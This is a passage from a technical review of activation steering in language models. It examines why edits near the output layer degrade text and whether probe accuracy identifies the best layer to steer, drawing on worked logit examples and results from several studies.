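where p is the unsteered probability of token t and p′ is the steered one. In the two-token example from the first section, where steering raised "yes" from 27% to 50% and then to 73%, the divergences are 0.12 and 0.46. Doubling the strength almost quadrupled the change in the output. To compare layers, the researcher would average D over many positions in a fixed set of texts and adjust the strength at each layer until the averages match.

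If late edits still produced worse text after this adjustment, larger changes to the output could not fully explain the damage. But edits with equal divergence can steer the model by different amounts, as Turner and colleagues showed by comparing a random vector with an anger vector. Small changes can also build up as the model writes, which a test on fixed texts doesn't capture.

None of the three studies matched relative norm or divergence across layers. The Gemma experiment by Goyal and colleagues comes closest to matching behaviour, and it showed no clear difference in fluency between layers 10 and 20 at the matched toxicity level. However, it tested only one small model, generating 20 tokens at a time.

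The direction of steering should also stay the same across layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B lost coherence at lower strengths, and more abruptly, when steered towards an extreme persona than when steered towards neutral behaviour. If a comparison mixes the two directions, as Suri and colleagues did with their random strengths, this difference could be mistaken for an effect of depth.

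### Why low perplexity can mean broken text

Repeated phrases lower perplexity, so Stolfo and colleagues treated very low perplexity as a warning. They used GPT-2 to score the outputs of each combination of layer and strength, and usually rejected a combination if even one output scored below 2.5. For instructions to include or avoid a particular word, they raised the limit to 4.

Some repetitive outputs still got through. In one story, Phi-3, steered to write in capitals, repeatedly described a character's redemption as a miracle. The story passed the automatic check for capitals, but its quality score, based on yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o answered about it, fell from 1 to 0.4.

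The settings that passed the filter included edits at layer 30 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers. So an edit very close to the output doesn't have to make a model loop. This is only weak evidence that such edits are safe, because the filter has no upper limit and would also accept nonsense that is hard to predict.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) accepts only results with a normalised perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5, treating values near zero as a sign of repetition and values above 1.5 as a sign of incoherence. The lower limit looks too loose to be very useful. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so if the normalised value is the steered perplexity divided by the unsteered one, it can only drop below 0.01 when the unsteered text has a perplexity above 100.

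Repetition doesn't always lower perplexity. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), repetition and perplexity both rose sharply when the researchers steered Gemma-2-2B beyond the best strength. A model can repeat nonsensical phrases, or produce loops for some prompts and gibberish for others. In the second case, mean perplexity can look normal. If normal text has a perplexity of 20, and steering turns half the outputs into loops with a perplexity of 2 and the other half into gibberish with a perplexity of 38, the mean is still 20.

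The scores also depend on which model computes them. A perplexity of 2.2 would be too high for Dang and Ngo, who treat anything above 2 as a sign of possible collapse, but too low to pass Stolfo and colleagues' test. This is probably because Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-2 score text from another model, while Dang and Ngo describe their measure as the model's own uncertainty. A model that always picks its most probable token usually gives its own text a low perplexity. Dang and Ngo combine perplexity with three other checks: repeated four-word sequences, stray characters from other writing systems, and how far a standard compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive loops shrink far more than ordinary prose.

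Tests of knowledge and reasoning are a poor substitute for these checks. Goyal and colleagues found that at the highest steering strength, GPT-2's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed, although almost all the text it wrote was unreadable. Most of these tests only require a model to rank a few answers, which it may still be able to do when it can no longer write a sentence. *Steering at the Source* similarly found that a test of instruction-following missed the first signs of lost coherence in Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity didn't fully track the loss either.

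Short outputs can also hide damage to fluency. In the compassion experiment, strengths of 4 and above lengthened the average reply from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Herbster and colleagues capped replies at 1,024 tokens, so many of these probably ran on until they were cut off. Even at the best setting, layer 29 at a strength of 2, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn of a conversation, and coherence declined. The 20-token continuations that Goyal and colleagues used would be too short to show this.

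## Why can an edit near the output disrupt the text?

An edit near the output can disrupt the text because it raises the scores of much the same tokens at every position, whether or not they fit the sentence. This follows from the arithmetic of the last layer and is the best supported of the proposed causes. Researchers have also suggested that too few layers remain to fit the change to the context, that the next token is already determined by then, and that an edit could interfere with how the last layers regulate the model's confidence in its predictions. Most of the experiments behind these explanations measured accuracy or the strength of steering, so they are better evidence on why a late edit might be weak than on why it might harm fluency. The evidence that late edits are worse at all is mixed.

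### A last-layer vector acts almost directly on the logits

Let h be the last activation, W_U the unembedding matrix and z the unsteered logits. If an operator adds a steering vector after the last layer, and we ignore the final normalisation for now, the new logits are

$$z' = W_U(h + \alpha v) = z + \alpha W_U v$$

The change in the logits, αW_U v, has one number for each token in the vocabulary. It doesn't depend on h, so it is the same for every prompt and position. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) writes the steered logits as the unembedding times the steered output vector for an edit at any layer, but after an earlier edit the change can differ between positions.

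The softmax turns an addition to a logit into a multiplication of the token's probability. If m is the list W_U v, the steered probability of token t is

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)\,e^{\alpha m_t}}{\sum_s p(s)\,e^{\alpha m_s}}$$

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives an exponential factor of this kind in a simplified model whose logits are a linear function of the edited vector. Adding 1 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against the other tokens by about 2.7, and adding 6 multiplies those odds by about 400.

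Suppose a model has written "Her heart was full" and has only four possible next tokens: "of", "the", a full stop and "joy", with logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0. It writes "of" 93% of the time and "joy" 0.6% of the time. A vector that adds 6 to the logit of "joy" and leaves the others unchanged raises the probability of "joy" to 72%, so the model usually writes "Her heart was full joy".

The same vector is much more useful one token later. Suppose the possible next tokens after "Her heart was full of" are "love", "joy", "hope" and "of", with logits of 4, 3, 2 and 0. The table shows the probability of "joy" at both positions for pushes of several sizes.

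| Added to the logit of "joy" | After "Her heart was full" | After "Her heart was full of" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 24% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 46% |
| 3 | 11% | 86% |
| 6 | 72% | 99% |

A push of 1 nearly doubles the chance of "joy" where the word fits and adds only about one percentage point where it doesn't. With a push of 3, the model breaks the grammar about one time in nine at positions where "joy" doesn't fit. A last-layer edit can therefore leave the text readable at low strength, but the operator can't strengthen the edit where the word fits without also strengthening it where the word doesn't.

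Adding the same vector at every token can also cause repetition. After "Her heart was full joy", the vector adds 6 to the logit of "joy" again. If the other logits stay about the same, the model has a 19% chance of writing "joy" five times in a row. A model that always picks its most probable token would write "joy" wherever the word's logit before the edit is less than 6 below the highest. Real steering vectors change many logits at once, so the text might fill up with several related words instead. Suri and colleagues also found loops when editing at layer 20 of 42, near the middle of the model, so repetition alone doesn't show that an edit was too late.

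The final normalisation changes this picture slightly. Llama and Qwen models divide the last activation by r, the root mean square of its numbers, before applying the unembedding. With r′ for the root mean square after the edit, and the normalisation's fixed weights again treated as part of the unembedding, the logits become

$$z' = \frac{r}{r'}\,z + \frac{\alpha}{r'}\,W_U v$$

The second term still pushes towards the same tokens in the same proportions, but its size now depends on the activation. The first term is the original logits, which shrink if the edit makes the activation longer. A vector as long as the activation and at right angles to it makes r′ about 1.41 times r. The logits 5, 2, 1 and 0 then become 3.5, 1.4, 0.7 and 0, and the probability of "of" falls from 93% to 83% even if the vector doesn't favour any other token.

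As alpha grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches a fixed list of logits that depends only on v. The model then draws every token from the same distribution, regardless of the prompt and the text so far. A strong enough edit after the last layer therefore ruins the text in any model with this design. We can't determine from the formula how strong the edit must be to do this, or whether a useful change in behaviour requires that much strength.

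### What trained last-layer vectors do

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, look most closely at how a last-layer vector works in a real model. They trained one steering vector at a time, at each layer in turn, using reinforcement learning to adjust it to earn more reward for correct answers to maths problems. The model's weights stayed fixed. They tested each vector on six maths benchmarks.

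In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last of the 28 layers (layer 27, counting from 0) raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, compared with 43.8% from training all the model's weights. To see which tokens the vector promoted, Sinii and colleagues measured its cosine similarity with each token's entry in the unembedding. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The closest match was "To", at 0.37.

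Across 1,000 prompts, the last-layer vector raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, mostly at the first position of the answer. Putting "To" at the start of the unsteered model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so much of the vector's benefit came from changing one word.

This supports the claim that a last-layer edit works by promoting particular tokens. It also shows that adding the same vector at every position need not cause repetition, since the model didn't fill its answers with "To". At most later positions, "To" is presumably so unlikely that the vector makes no difference. If a token's logit is 10 below the highest, adding 3 still leaves the token with a probability below 0.1%. Reinforcement learning also discourages vectors that ruin the text, because a garbled answer is unlikely to be correct, but the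 difference-in-means method has no such safeguard.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, but more weakly. The last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" at the start of the answer, but it didn't closely match any single token. When the model always picked its most probable token, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than adding the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector may also have disturbed later tokens, because it can't act on the first position alone. This is the closest they come to evidence of damage, which they measured as lost accuracy on maths problems.

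*Label-free steering* (2026) repeated this kind of training on Qwen2.5-7B, with vectors at every layer, and again found "To" among the final layer's top tokens, along with "of". The tokens changed with the required format. For MathVista, a set of maths problems with images, the model had to put its answers inside a box. The top token for that vector at the final layer was the digit 0, and other digits, answer letters and a backslash also ranked high, all of which are useful for writing a boxed answer. In the middle of a sentence, a strong push towards digits and backslashes would be much more disruptive than one towards "To".

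### Few layers remain to fit the change to the context

To measure how much later layers adapt an edit to each token, Sinii and colleagues compared the change at each token with the average change over all tokens. In the Qwen model, the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 one layer after the edit. Later layers then turned the constant edit into different changes for different tokens, so the similarity fell, although it stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the output.

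Unlike the layer sweeps, another of their comparisons kept the vector the same and changed only the number of remaining layers. They took the vector trained for layer 26, the second-to-last layer. When they added it at that layer, the last layer processed it and accuracy reached 36.9%. When they added it after the last layer, it did only about as well as the vector trained for that position, which had reached 29.4%.

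Most of the improvement came from the last layer's MLP. Adding the vector between the attention block and the MLP kept more than half of the accuracy gain. By this point each position already contains information from the earlier text, so the MLP can process the same vector differently at each one. The steered model still favoured "To" as its first word, but it also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution" in some places and started new lines or code comments in others.

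Having one layer left after the edit therefore makes a large difference, at least for these trained vectors. Accuracy was highest at layer 16, at 40.1%, compared with 38.2% at layer 25 and about 37% at layer 26. If these results carry over to other kinds of steering, having too few layers left is mainly a problem for edits at the very last layer. The number of remaining layers isn't the only factor, because layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%. Sinii and colleagues trace that drop to the way layer 25 normalises its input.

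In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) show more directly how a late change can produce text that doesn't fit. They gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice exam question with the options A, B, C and D. At one layer, they replaced the activation where the answer would appear with one from a task in which the model labels a text's sentiment as positive or negative. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. The model answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after the transition from layers that gather the possible answers to layers that choose among them.

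When the activation was replaced in an early layer, later layers could still use attention to get information from the exam question and adapt the foreign activation to it. When it was replaced after the transition, the model carried the wrong task through to the output. Replacing a whole activation is much more drastic than adding a steering vector, which leaves the original activation in place. The experiment shows that later layers can repair a badly fitting change, but it doesn't show how many layers are needed to adapt to a normal steering vector.

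The layers in the second half of a model may do less of this repair than one would expect from their number. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer changed them a lot in the first half of the model and much less in the second. The second-half layers still mattered for the current token but depended little on one another.

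If these layers also respond weakly to a steering vector, an edit just past the middle would already receive little further processing. That would fit the steep drop that Panickssery and colleagues found around layer 17 of 32, but it fits poorly with the large effect of a single remaining layer in the maths experiments. Csordás and colleagues removed a layer's normal contribution, which in the second half is small compared with the residual stream. A larger added vector could therefore cause a stronger response.

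They also skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked at the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except at some layers near the very top. A late edit may therefore change the current token without giving the model much information to use for the rest of the sentence. The word the model wrote can still affect later tokens, because it becomes part of the text. In the invented example, the model could continue from "full joy", but the vector would push it towards "joy" again.

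### The model may already have settled on a token

Vocabulary commitment is the depth at which the model's eventual output token first ranks high under the logit lens. According to this explanation, steering works before that point because the model represents a general idea but not yet a particular word. After that point, the edit has to overcome the strong lead of a particular word.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested the timing in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that accepts text, audio and images. They steered it towards joy, anger or sadness at every layer and scored the emotion in its output with a separate classifier. They also trained probes to recognise emotions, and used the logit lens on 90 runs to see when the word for the target emotion entered the top 50 candidates.

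| Event | Layer |
|---|---|
| Steering has its largest effect | 19 |
| Probe accuracy reaches 95% of its maximum | 20 |
| The emotion token first enters the top 50 (median) | 23 |

The emotion token's median rank was in the tens of thousands up to layer 22, then jumped to first or second at layer 23. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering works best after the model has formed a stable representation of the emotion but before its choice of token is fixed.

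The order of the first two events is less certain than the table suggests. In the sweep, the steering effect peaked at layer 18 with one strength and at layer 20, which matches the probe result, with a higher one. The figure of 19 lies between them. It just meets a criterion Wang and colleagues set in advance, that steering should peak no more than four layers from commitment. A peak at 18 would have failed that test. Steering more clearly precedes commitment, since even the later peak comes three layers before the emotion token appears.

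The raw logit lens, which works poorly on some models, may also place the commitment at too late a layer. Gupta and colleagues instead used the tuned lens, which has a correction trained separately for each layer to convert its activations into the form the unembedding takes as input. The emotion token might have ranked high before layer 23 with such a correction.

The biggest problem with using this timing to explain damaged text is that the late edit didn't damage the text. When Wang and colleagues added a joy vector only at layer 27, with a length equal to 12% of the activation's, the joy score rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as with a random vector of that length. At this strength, none of the outputs counted as degraded.

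Layer 27 is the last layer, so a vector added there acts directly on the logits. A large enough vector in the right direction will make any token rank first, provided the unembedding allows it. Wang and colleagues argue that an edit at this layer can no longer change a choice the model has already made, but that can't be true at every strength. The joy vector failed either because it was too short or because it didn't point towards words that would make the text more joyful.

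Commitment could still damage the text indirectly. Once one token has a large lead, only a strong late edit can change the outcome, and an operator who sees no effect is likely to raise alpha. The edit then applies with the same increased strength at positions where the lead is smaller, including some where the promoted token is ungrammatical. This seems plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't try higher strengths at layer 27 to see whether the text would break down before the emotion changed.

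Models also form predictions for some kinds of words at earlier layers than for others. Gupta and colleagues tracked predictions through the layers of four models, including Llama3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. Tokens for punctuation and for function words, such as "the" and "of", ranked highly at earlier layers than those for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In answers of several tokens, the first token took the most layers to appear. For example, after "New", the rest of "New York City" takes fewer layers to predict.

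A middle-layer edit may therefore influence the choice of nouns and verbs while leaving easy grammatical choices alone, whereas a strong last-layer edit may override both. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this with steering. Function words also appear early partly because models favour common tokens before they have processed the context. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common more than 75% of the time, and later layers replaced almost 80% of these predictions, so a high early rank for "of" doesn't always mean that the prediction is final.

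### Late layers adjust the model's confidence

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that a language model works in four overlapping stages. The model first combines nearby tokens into words and names. It then builds features, such as the topic or sentiment. From about halfway, it turns these features into candidate tokens, and in the final layers it sharpens the prediction by removing features no longer useful.

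Their evidence for the last two stages includes two types of neuron, the individual units inside an MLP. Prediction neurons raise the probability of certain tokens and are most common about 85% of the way through the model. Suppression neurons lower the probability of certain tokens and are most common in the final layers. A vector added after the suppression neurons could promote unsuitable tokens that those neurons would no longer be able to suppress. A vector added just before them might cause them to suppress the wrong tokens.

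Lad and colleagues didn't steer the models, so neither possibility has direct support. They deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and these changes did little harm in the middle layers. When they swapped the last two layers, the Pythia models spread their probability over many tokens and made poor predictions, while the GPT-2 models mostly kept their original predictions. The final layers are therefore more sensitive in some models than in others. The first layer was extremely sensitive in both families, which is a reason to expect disruption from edits at either end. Lad and colleagues call their evidence for the stages tentative.

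*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more specific mechanism in entropy neurons, which make a model less confident without greatly changing which token it ranks highest. These neurons sit in the last layer and add to the residual stream in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. This makes the activation longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink. In the earlier example, adding a vector at right angles to the activation had the same effect, lowering the probability of "of" from 93% to 83%.

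Researchers tested this mechanism in GPT-2 Small by holding each neuron at its average value and measuring the change in the model's prediction error. They then repeated the test with the normalisation held fixed. Much of the effect disappeared for six entropy neurons, but there was no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in larger models, including Llama 2 7B.

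A steering vector could accidentally reduce the model's confidence in the same way. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, unlikely tokens then appear more often, which could produce odd words or nonsense but wouldn't explain loops. If the model always picks the most probable token, shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change the text.

The entropy neurons also respond to repetition. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model became much more confident during the copy because it could predict what came next. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its first-passage average, the entropy (spread) of the model's probabilities fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been limiting the model's confidence that the repetition would continue.

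The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that late edits cause loops by disabling this safeguard. A vector added after the last layer can't change the entropy neurons' output at that position, and the neurons can still respond at later positions when the text begins to repeat. Their response shrinks the original logits and the steering push by the same factor, so the top token stays the same. This might make the loop easier to escape if the model samples, but not if it always picks the top token.

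A later study by Csordás and colleagues supports the general idea that late layers refine predictions. When they applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B, the intermediate predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the model. The last few layers also changed the residual stream more than those just before them. They used only ten maths problems for most of these measurements. They also studied whole layers and blocks, so they didn't test the roles of suppression and entropy neurons.

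### A constant vector may be the wrong kind of late edit

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, separated the effect of depth from the effect of using one fixed vector. They trained edits to make each original model imitate a version that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as maths, science and coding. Adding one fixed vector at each selected layer recovered more than 85% of the improvement on most tasks.

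They also edited one depth at a time by adding a fixed vector, by using LoRA, which adds a small trainable change to a layer's weights, or by retraining all the weights in the selected layer. The fixed vectors worked well in the early and middle layers but less well near the output. The two weight-based methods stayed effective at every depth tested. So editing the late layers could still improve the model's answers, provided the change could depend on the input.

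Cai and colleagues checked whether the late vectors had received a weaker training signal. The signal was similarly strong in early and late layers, and training for longer didn't close the gap. The directions that training indicated for different tokens agreed more at late layers, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.14 compared with 0.019 earlier, so tokens didn't need more varied directions near the output. Both figures are low, but if agreement on direction were all that mattered, the trend would favour a shared vector near the output.

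They then let the strength of the vector vary from token to token. In its simplest form, the edit is

$$h' = h + b\,\sigma(a \cdot h)$$

Here b is a fixed direction, a is a second trained vector, and σ is a gate that converts the match between a and the current activation into a strength. The edit pushes every token in the same direction, but some much less than others. This gated edit improved performance at all four late layers tested. A control with the same number of trained values but a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement, so the extra values do not explain it.

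At the late layers, the gate was usually close to 0 or 1, so it mostly switched the vector on or off. In the early and middle layers, it took a wider range of values. The invented example needs this on-off control. After "Her heart was full", a gate of 0 leaves the probability of "joy" at 0.6%, whereas a constant push of 3 would raise it to 11%. After "Her heart was full of", a gate of 1 with a push of 3 raises it to 86%.

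These results suggest that combining a constant vector with a late layer causes the disruption. In the middle of the model, the vector can stay constant because later layers adjust its effect to each position, but an edit near the output has to make that adjustment itself. One direction with a variable strength worked better in late layers than a constant vector, and letting the gates control more directions improved the edits further. With 16 directions, they worked almost as well as retraining the layer.

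Cai and colleagues measured task scores and how closely the steered model matched its teacher, but they acknowledge that they didn't test open-ended writing. If using a constant edit also damages fluency, a gated edit at a late layer should produce better text than a constant one that changes the behaviour by the same amount.

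## Does probe accuracy show which layer to edit?

Probe accuracy can rule out layers where a model hasn't yet formed a concept, but it doesn't reliably show which of the remaining layers is best to edit. Probes often score almost equally well from the middle of a model to its output, while the effect of steering can vary enormously over the same range. Researchers use probes to choose layers because they can get the activations for every layer by running the model once on each labelled example, without having to generate or grade any text.

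### From probe scores to a choice of layer

To choose a layer for steering truthfulness, for example, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Collect labelled examples, such as questions paired with true and false answers.
2. Run the model on each example and record the residual stream at every layer, usually at the last token.
3. Set some examples aside, and use the rest to train one linear probe per layer.
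4. Score each probe on the examples set aside.
5. Edit the layer with the highest score, or the K layers with the highest scores.

The score is usually accuracy, the share of labels the probe gets right. Some papers instead use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

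Li and colleagues used this procedure for inference-time intervention, but they ranked attention heads instead of layers. On 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, the probes for many heads in LLaMA-7B scored no better than chance, while the best probe, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. They shifted the outputs of the K highest-scoring heads along the truthful direction, scaling each shift by how much that head's activations normally vary in that direction. The probes didn't determine K or the steering strength, so Li and colleagues had to find both with a sweep.

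Chu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models*, ranked whole layers. Their system trains a probe at every layer for an attribute such as toxicity, then edits the top K layers. To test how much the ranking helped, they edited a block of middle layers instead.

Editing the middle layers increased refusals nearly as much as editing the layers the probes selected. In Llama 2 7B, the refusal rate on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, rose from 55% to 86% with the probe-selected layers and to 84% with the middle layers. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it rose from 66% to 81% with the probe-selected layers and to 78% with the middle layers. Across these two benchmarks and two sizes of Llama 2, the increase with the middle layers was between 76% and 95% of the increase with the probe-selected layers. The two sets of layers probably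 overlapped, because Chu and colleagues also found that middle layers tended to work best. The probes therefore added little to the simple rule of editing the middle layers, though they may still have chosen good layers.

Both methods assume that if a concept is readable at a layer, editing that layer can change the model's behaviour. A probe tests only whether the concept is readable. Testing the assumption requires steering at every layer and comparing the results with the probe scores.

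### Peaks seven to ten layers apart

Wang and colleagues made this comparison for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and two other multimodal models.

| Model (layers) | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Distance | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28) | 27 | 20 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32) | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36) | 10 | 19 | 9 | 0.36 |

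A correlation of 1 would mean that probe accuracy and the steering effect rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Before the cross-model comparison, Wang and colleagues decided to conclude that reading and steering favour different layers if the correlation was below 0.30 or if the best layer to probe and the best layer to steer were at least five layers apart. All three models met the distance criterion, but none met the correlation criterion. The results are more mixed than the paper's title, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, suggests, because layers with better probes tended to steer better even though the layer with the best probe was not the best one to steer.

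The distance also depends on what counts as the probe's best layer. In Qwen, accuracy kept rising until the last layer, but it was already close to its maximum at layer 20, which was also the best layer for steering at the higher strength. A researcher who chose the first layer with nearly the highest accuracy would have found a good layer for steering.

The Qwen probes were also unusual because Wang and colleagues trained them on activations from audio or images and tested them on activations from text. They were looking for a representation of emotion that all three share. A probe trained and tested on text might be most accurate at a different layer.

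The evidence from MiniCPM is the weakest. When Wang and colleagues added joy vectors at four of its layers, the joy score rose by only 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.064 to 0.122. If steering hardly works in this model, the position of its best layer could be mostly noise.

### What the 26-fold gap measures

The paper's most prominent claim is that steering Qwen towards joy is about 26 times as effective in the right range of layers as at the layer where the probe is most accurate. The figure comes from a test on 30 prompts.

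| Layers edited | Change in joy score | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The ratio of 26 is 0.549 divided by 0.021, so it compares an edit at four layers with an edit at one. Each of the four layers also received the full strength of the single-layer edit. Comparing layer 18 with layer 27 gives a ratio of about 7.

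Wang and colleagues conclude that the position of the edit matters more than the number of layers edited, because moving from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by 7, while adding three layers multiplies it by less than 4. In absolute terms, however, the extra layers matter more. They account for 0.397 of the total difference of 0.528, or about three quarters, and the move accounts for the other 0.131.

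The ratios are also unstable because their denominator, the effect at layer 27, is too close to zero. If we first subtract the change caused by a random vector, the ratio of 26 becomes more than 300. The interval for layer 18 just includes zero and overlaps the interval for layer 27, so this test alone doesn't establish that layer 18 is better.

The sweep over all 28 layers is better evidence because it generated five responses to each of 20 prompts at every layer. Steering raised joy by 0.194 at layer 18, but its effect was close to zero at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. The probe was most accurate at layer 27, so its most accurate layer was a poor place to steer, although how many times worse is unknown. There was already reason to be cautious about steering there, because it is the last layer and a vector added to it acts almost directly on the logits.

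### Mixed results in speech recognition

Speech recognition models make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce these gaps in three models by steering at one layer. They shifted the activations for recordings of a group with more errors, such as teenagers, towards those of a group with fewer errors, such as people in their forties.

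For some combinations of model and group, they correlated the layers' ranks for probe accuracy with their ranks for the reduction in errors. The reported correlations vary widely:

| Model | Speaker attribute | Steering vector | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Sex | Difference-in-means | 0.00 |
| Whisper | Sex | Probe weights | −0.29 (not significant) |
| HuBERT | Age | Difference-in-means | 0.64 |
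| HuBERT (other recordings) | Age | Probe weights | 0.51 |

For age in HuBERT, with the difference-in-means vector, the best layer was 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. For sex in Whisper, the best layer was 9 for the probe and 23 for steering. A researcher who had tested only HuBERT could have concluded that probes are a good guide to which layer to edit, and one who had tested only Whisper could have concluded that they are useless.

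The correlations may be low partly because steering had little effect. Bourrel and colleagues repeated 22 of the edits, mostly promising ones, and none lowered the error rate for the targeted group by more than 0.7 percentage points. When effects are this small, chance strongly affects how the layers rank.

For the experiment to work, the model must also make mistakes because of the speaker's sex, not merely represent it. In one test on Wav2Vec2, the third model, the next layer's probe classified 8% of male speakers' recordings as female before the edit and nearly 100% after it. The error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%. The final layer's probe classified about 40% of the recordings as female with or without the edit, so the later layers had cancelled the shift.

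### Accuracy hardly changes after the early layers

The clearest reason for the failures comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They trained probes and steered at ten depths in three chat models. Within each model, the steering vector had the same length relative to the activation at every layer, so the growth of the residual stream doesn't distort the comparison. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

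| Layer | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.957 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 0.427 | 0.979 | 0.457 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.977 | 1.109 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.974 | 1.065 |
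| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.041 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

The truthfulness effect is the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. The sentiment effect is the change in its preference for positive over negative words. Both are on logarithmic scales, but the two columns aren't comparable.

Between layers 12 and 28, the truthfulness AUROC falls by only 0.021, while the steering effect falls by 97%. Across all the models and concepts, AUROC varied by no more than 0.04 from three eighths of the model's depth onwards. When scores are this close, small differences in the data can decide which layer scores highest. This may be why the probe peaks found by Wang and colleagues ranged from 29% of the model's depth to the last layer. AUROC also can't rise above 1, which leaves little room to distinguish good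 layers from better ones. Some other separation scores, such as d-prime, have no upper limit.

The table also suggests how the two curves can correlate even when their peaks are far apart. Over the ten layers, the correlation between AUROC and the truthfulness effect is 0.51, similar to the figures for the multimodal models. It drops to 0.33 without layer 4, so much of the correlation comes from one early layer where both the probe and the steering do badly.

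Steering for sentiment remains strong up to layer 28, while late edits fail for truthfulness, yet the AUROC values for the two concepts are much the same. The difference in steering may come from how the effect is measured. A late edit can directly raise the scores of positive words, but a preference for a true answer depends on the probabilities of all the words in it. The probe scores don't predict which of the two concepts late edits will work for.

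### A model may not use what a probe can read

A layer can contain information that has no influence on the behaviour a researcher wants to change. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found an example in Gemma 3 4B while studying gambling. People take different risks after a loss on paper, which they might still recover, than after a settled loss. Walsh and Barkett computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts describing open and settled outcomes. The vector also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts written by a different model.

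They then added the vector at several strengths and asked the model to bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the bet was zero at every strength. The mean rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards settled outcomes or towards open ones, so the vector wasn't controlling the choice.

The result is limited evidence because Walsh and Barkett steered only at layer 18. They also set the strengths as fixed numbers rather than as a share of the residual norm, so the edits may have been too weak. Still, the result shows that a vector can separate two kinds of prompt without being useful for changing the model's decisions.

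High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's label. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

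| ELMo layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes for parts of speech are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily in layer 1, which would help them guess parts of speech without any grammatical information. A probe for flattery could similarly score well by detecting the word "brilliant". Hewitt and Liang didn't steer the model, so we don't know whether selectivity would be a better way to choose which layers to edit.

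In a 2023 study of weight editing, Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact in a particular layer did not predict which layer's weights were best to edit to change that fact. They located facts by intervening on activations instead of training probes, so even a method that tests whether a layer affects the model's answer may not show where to edit.

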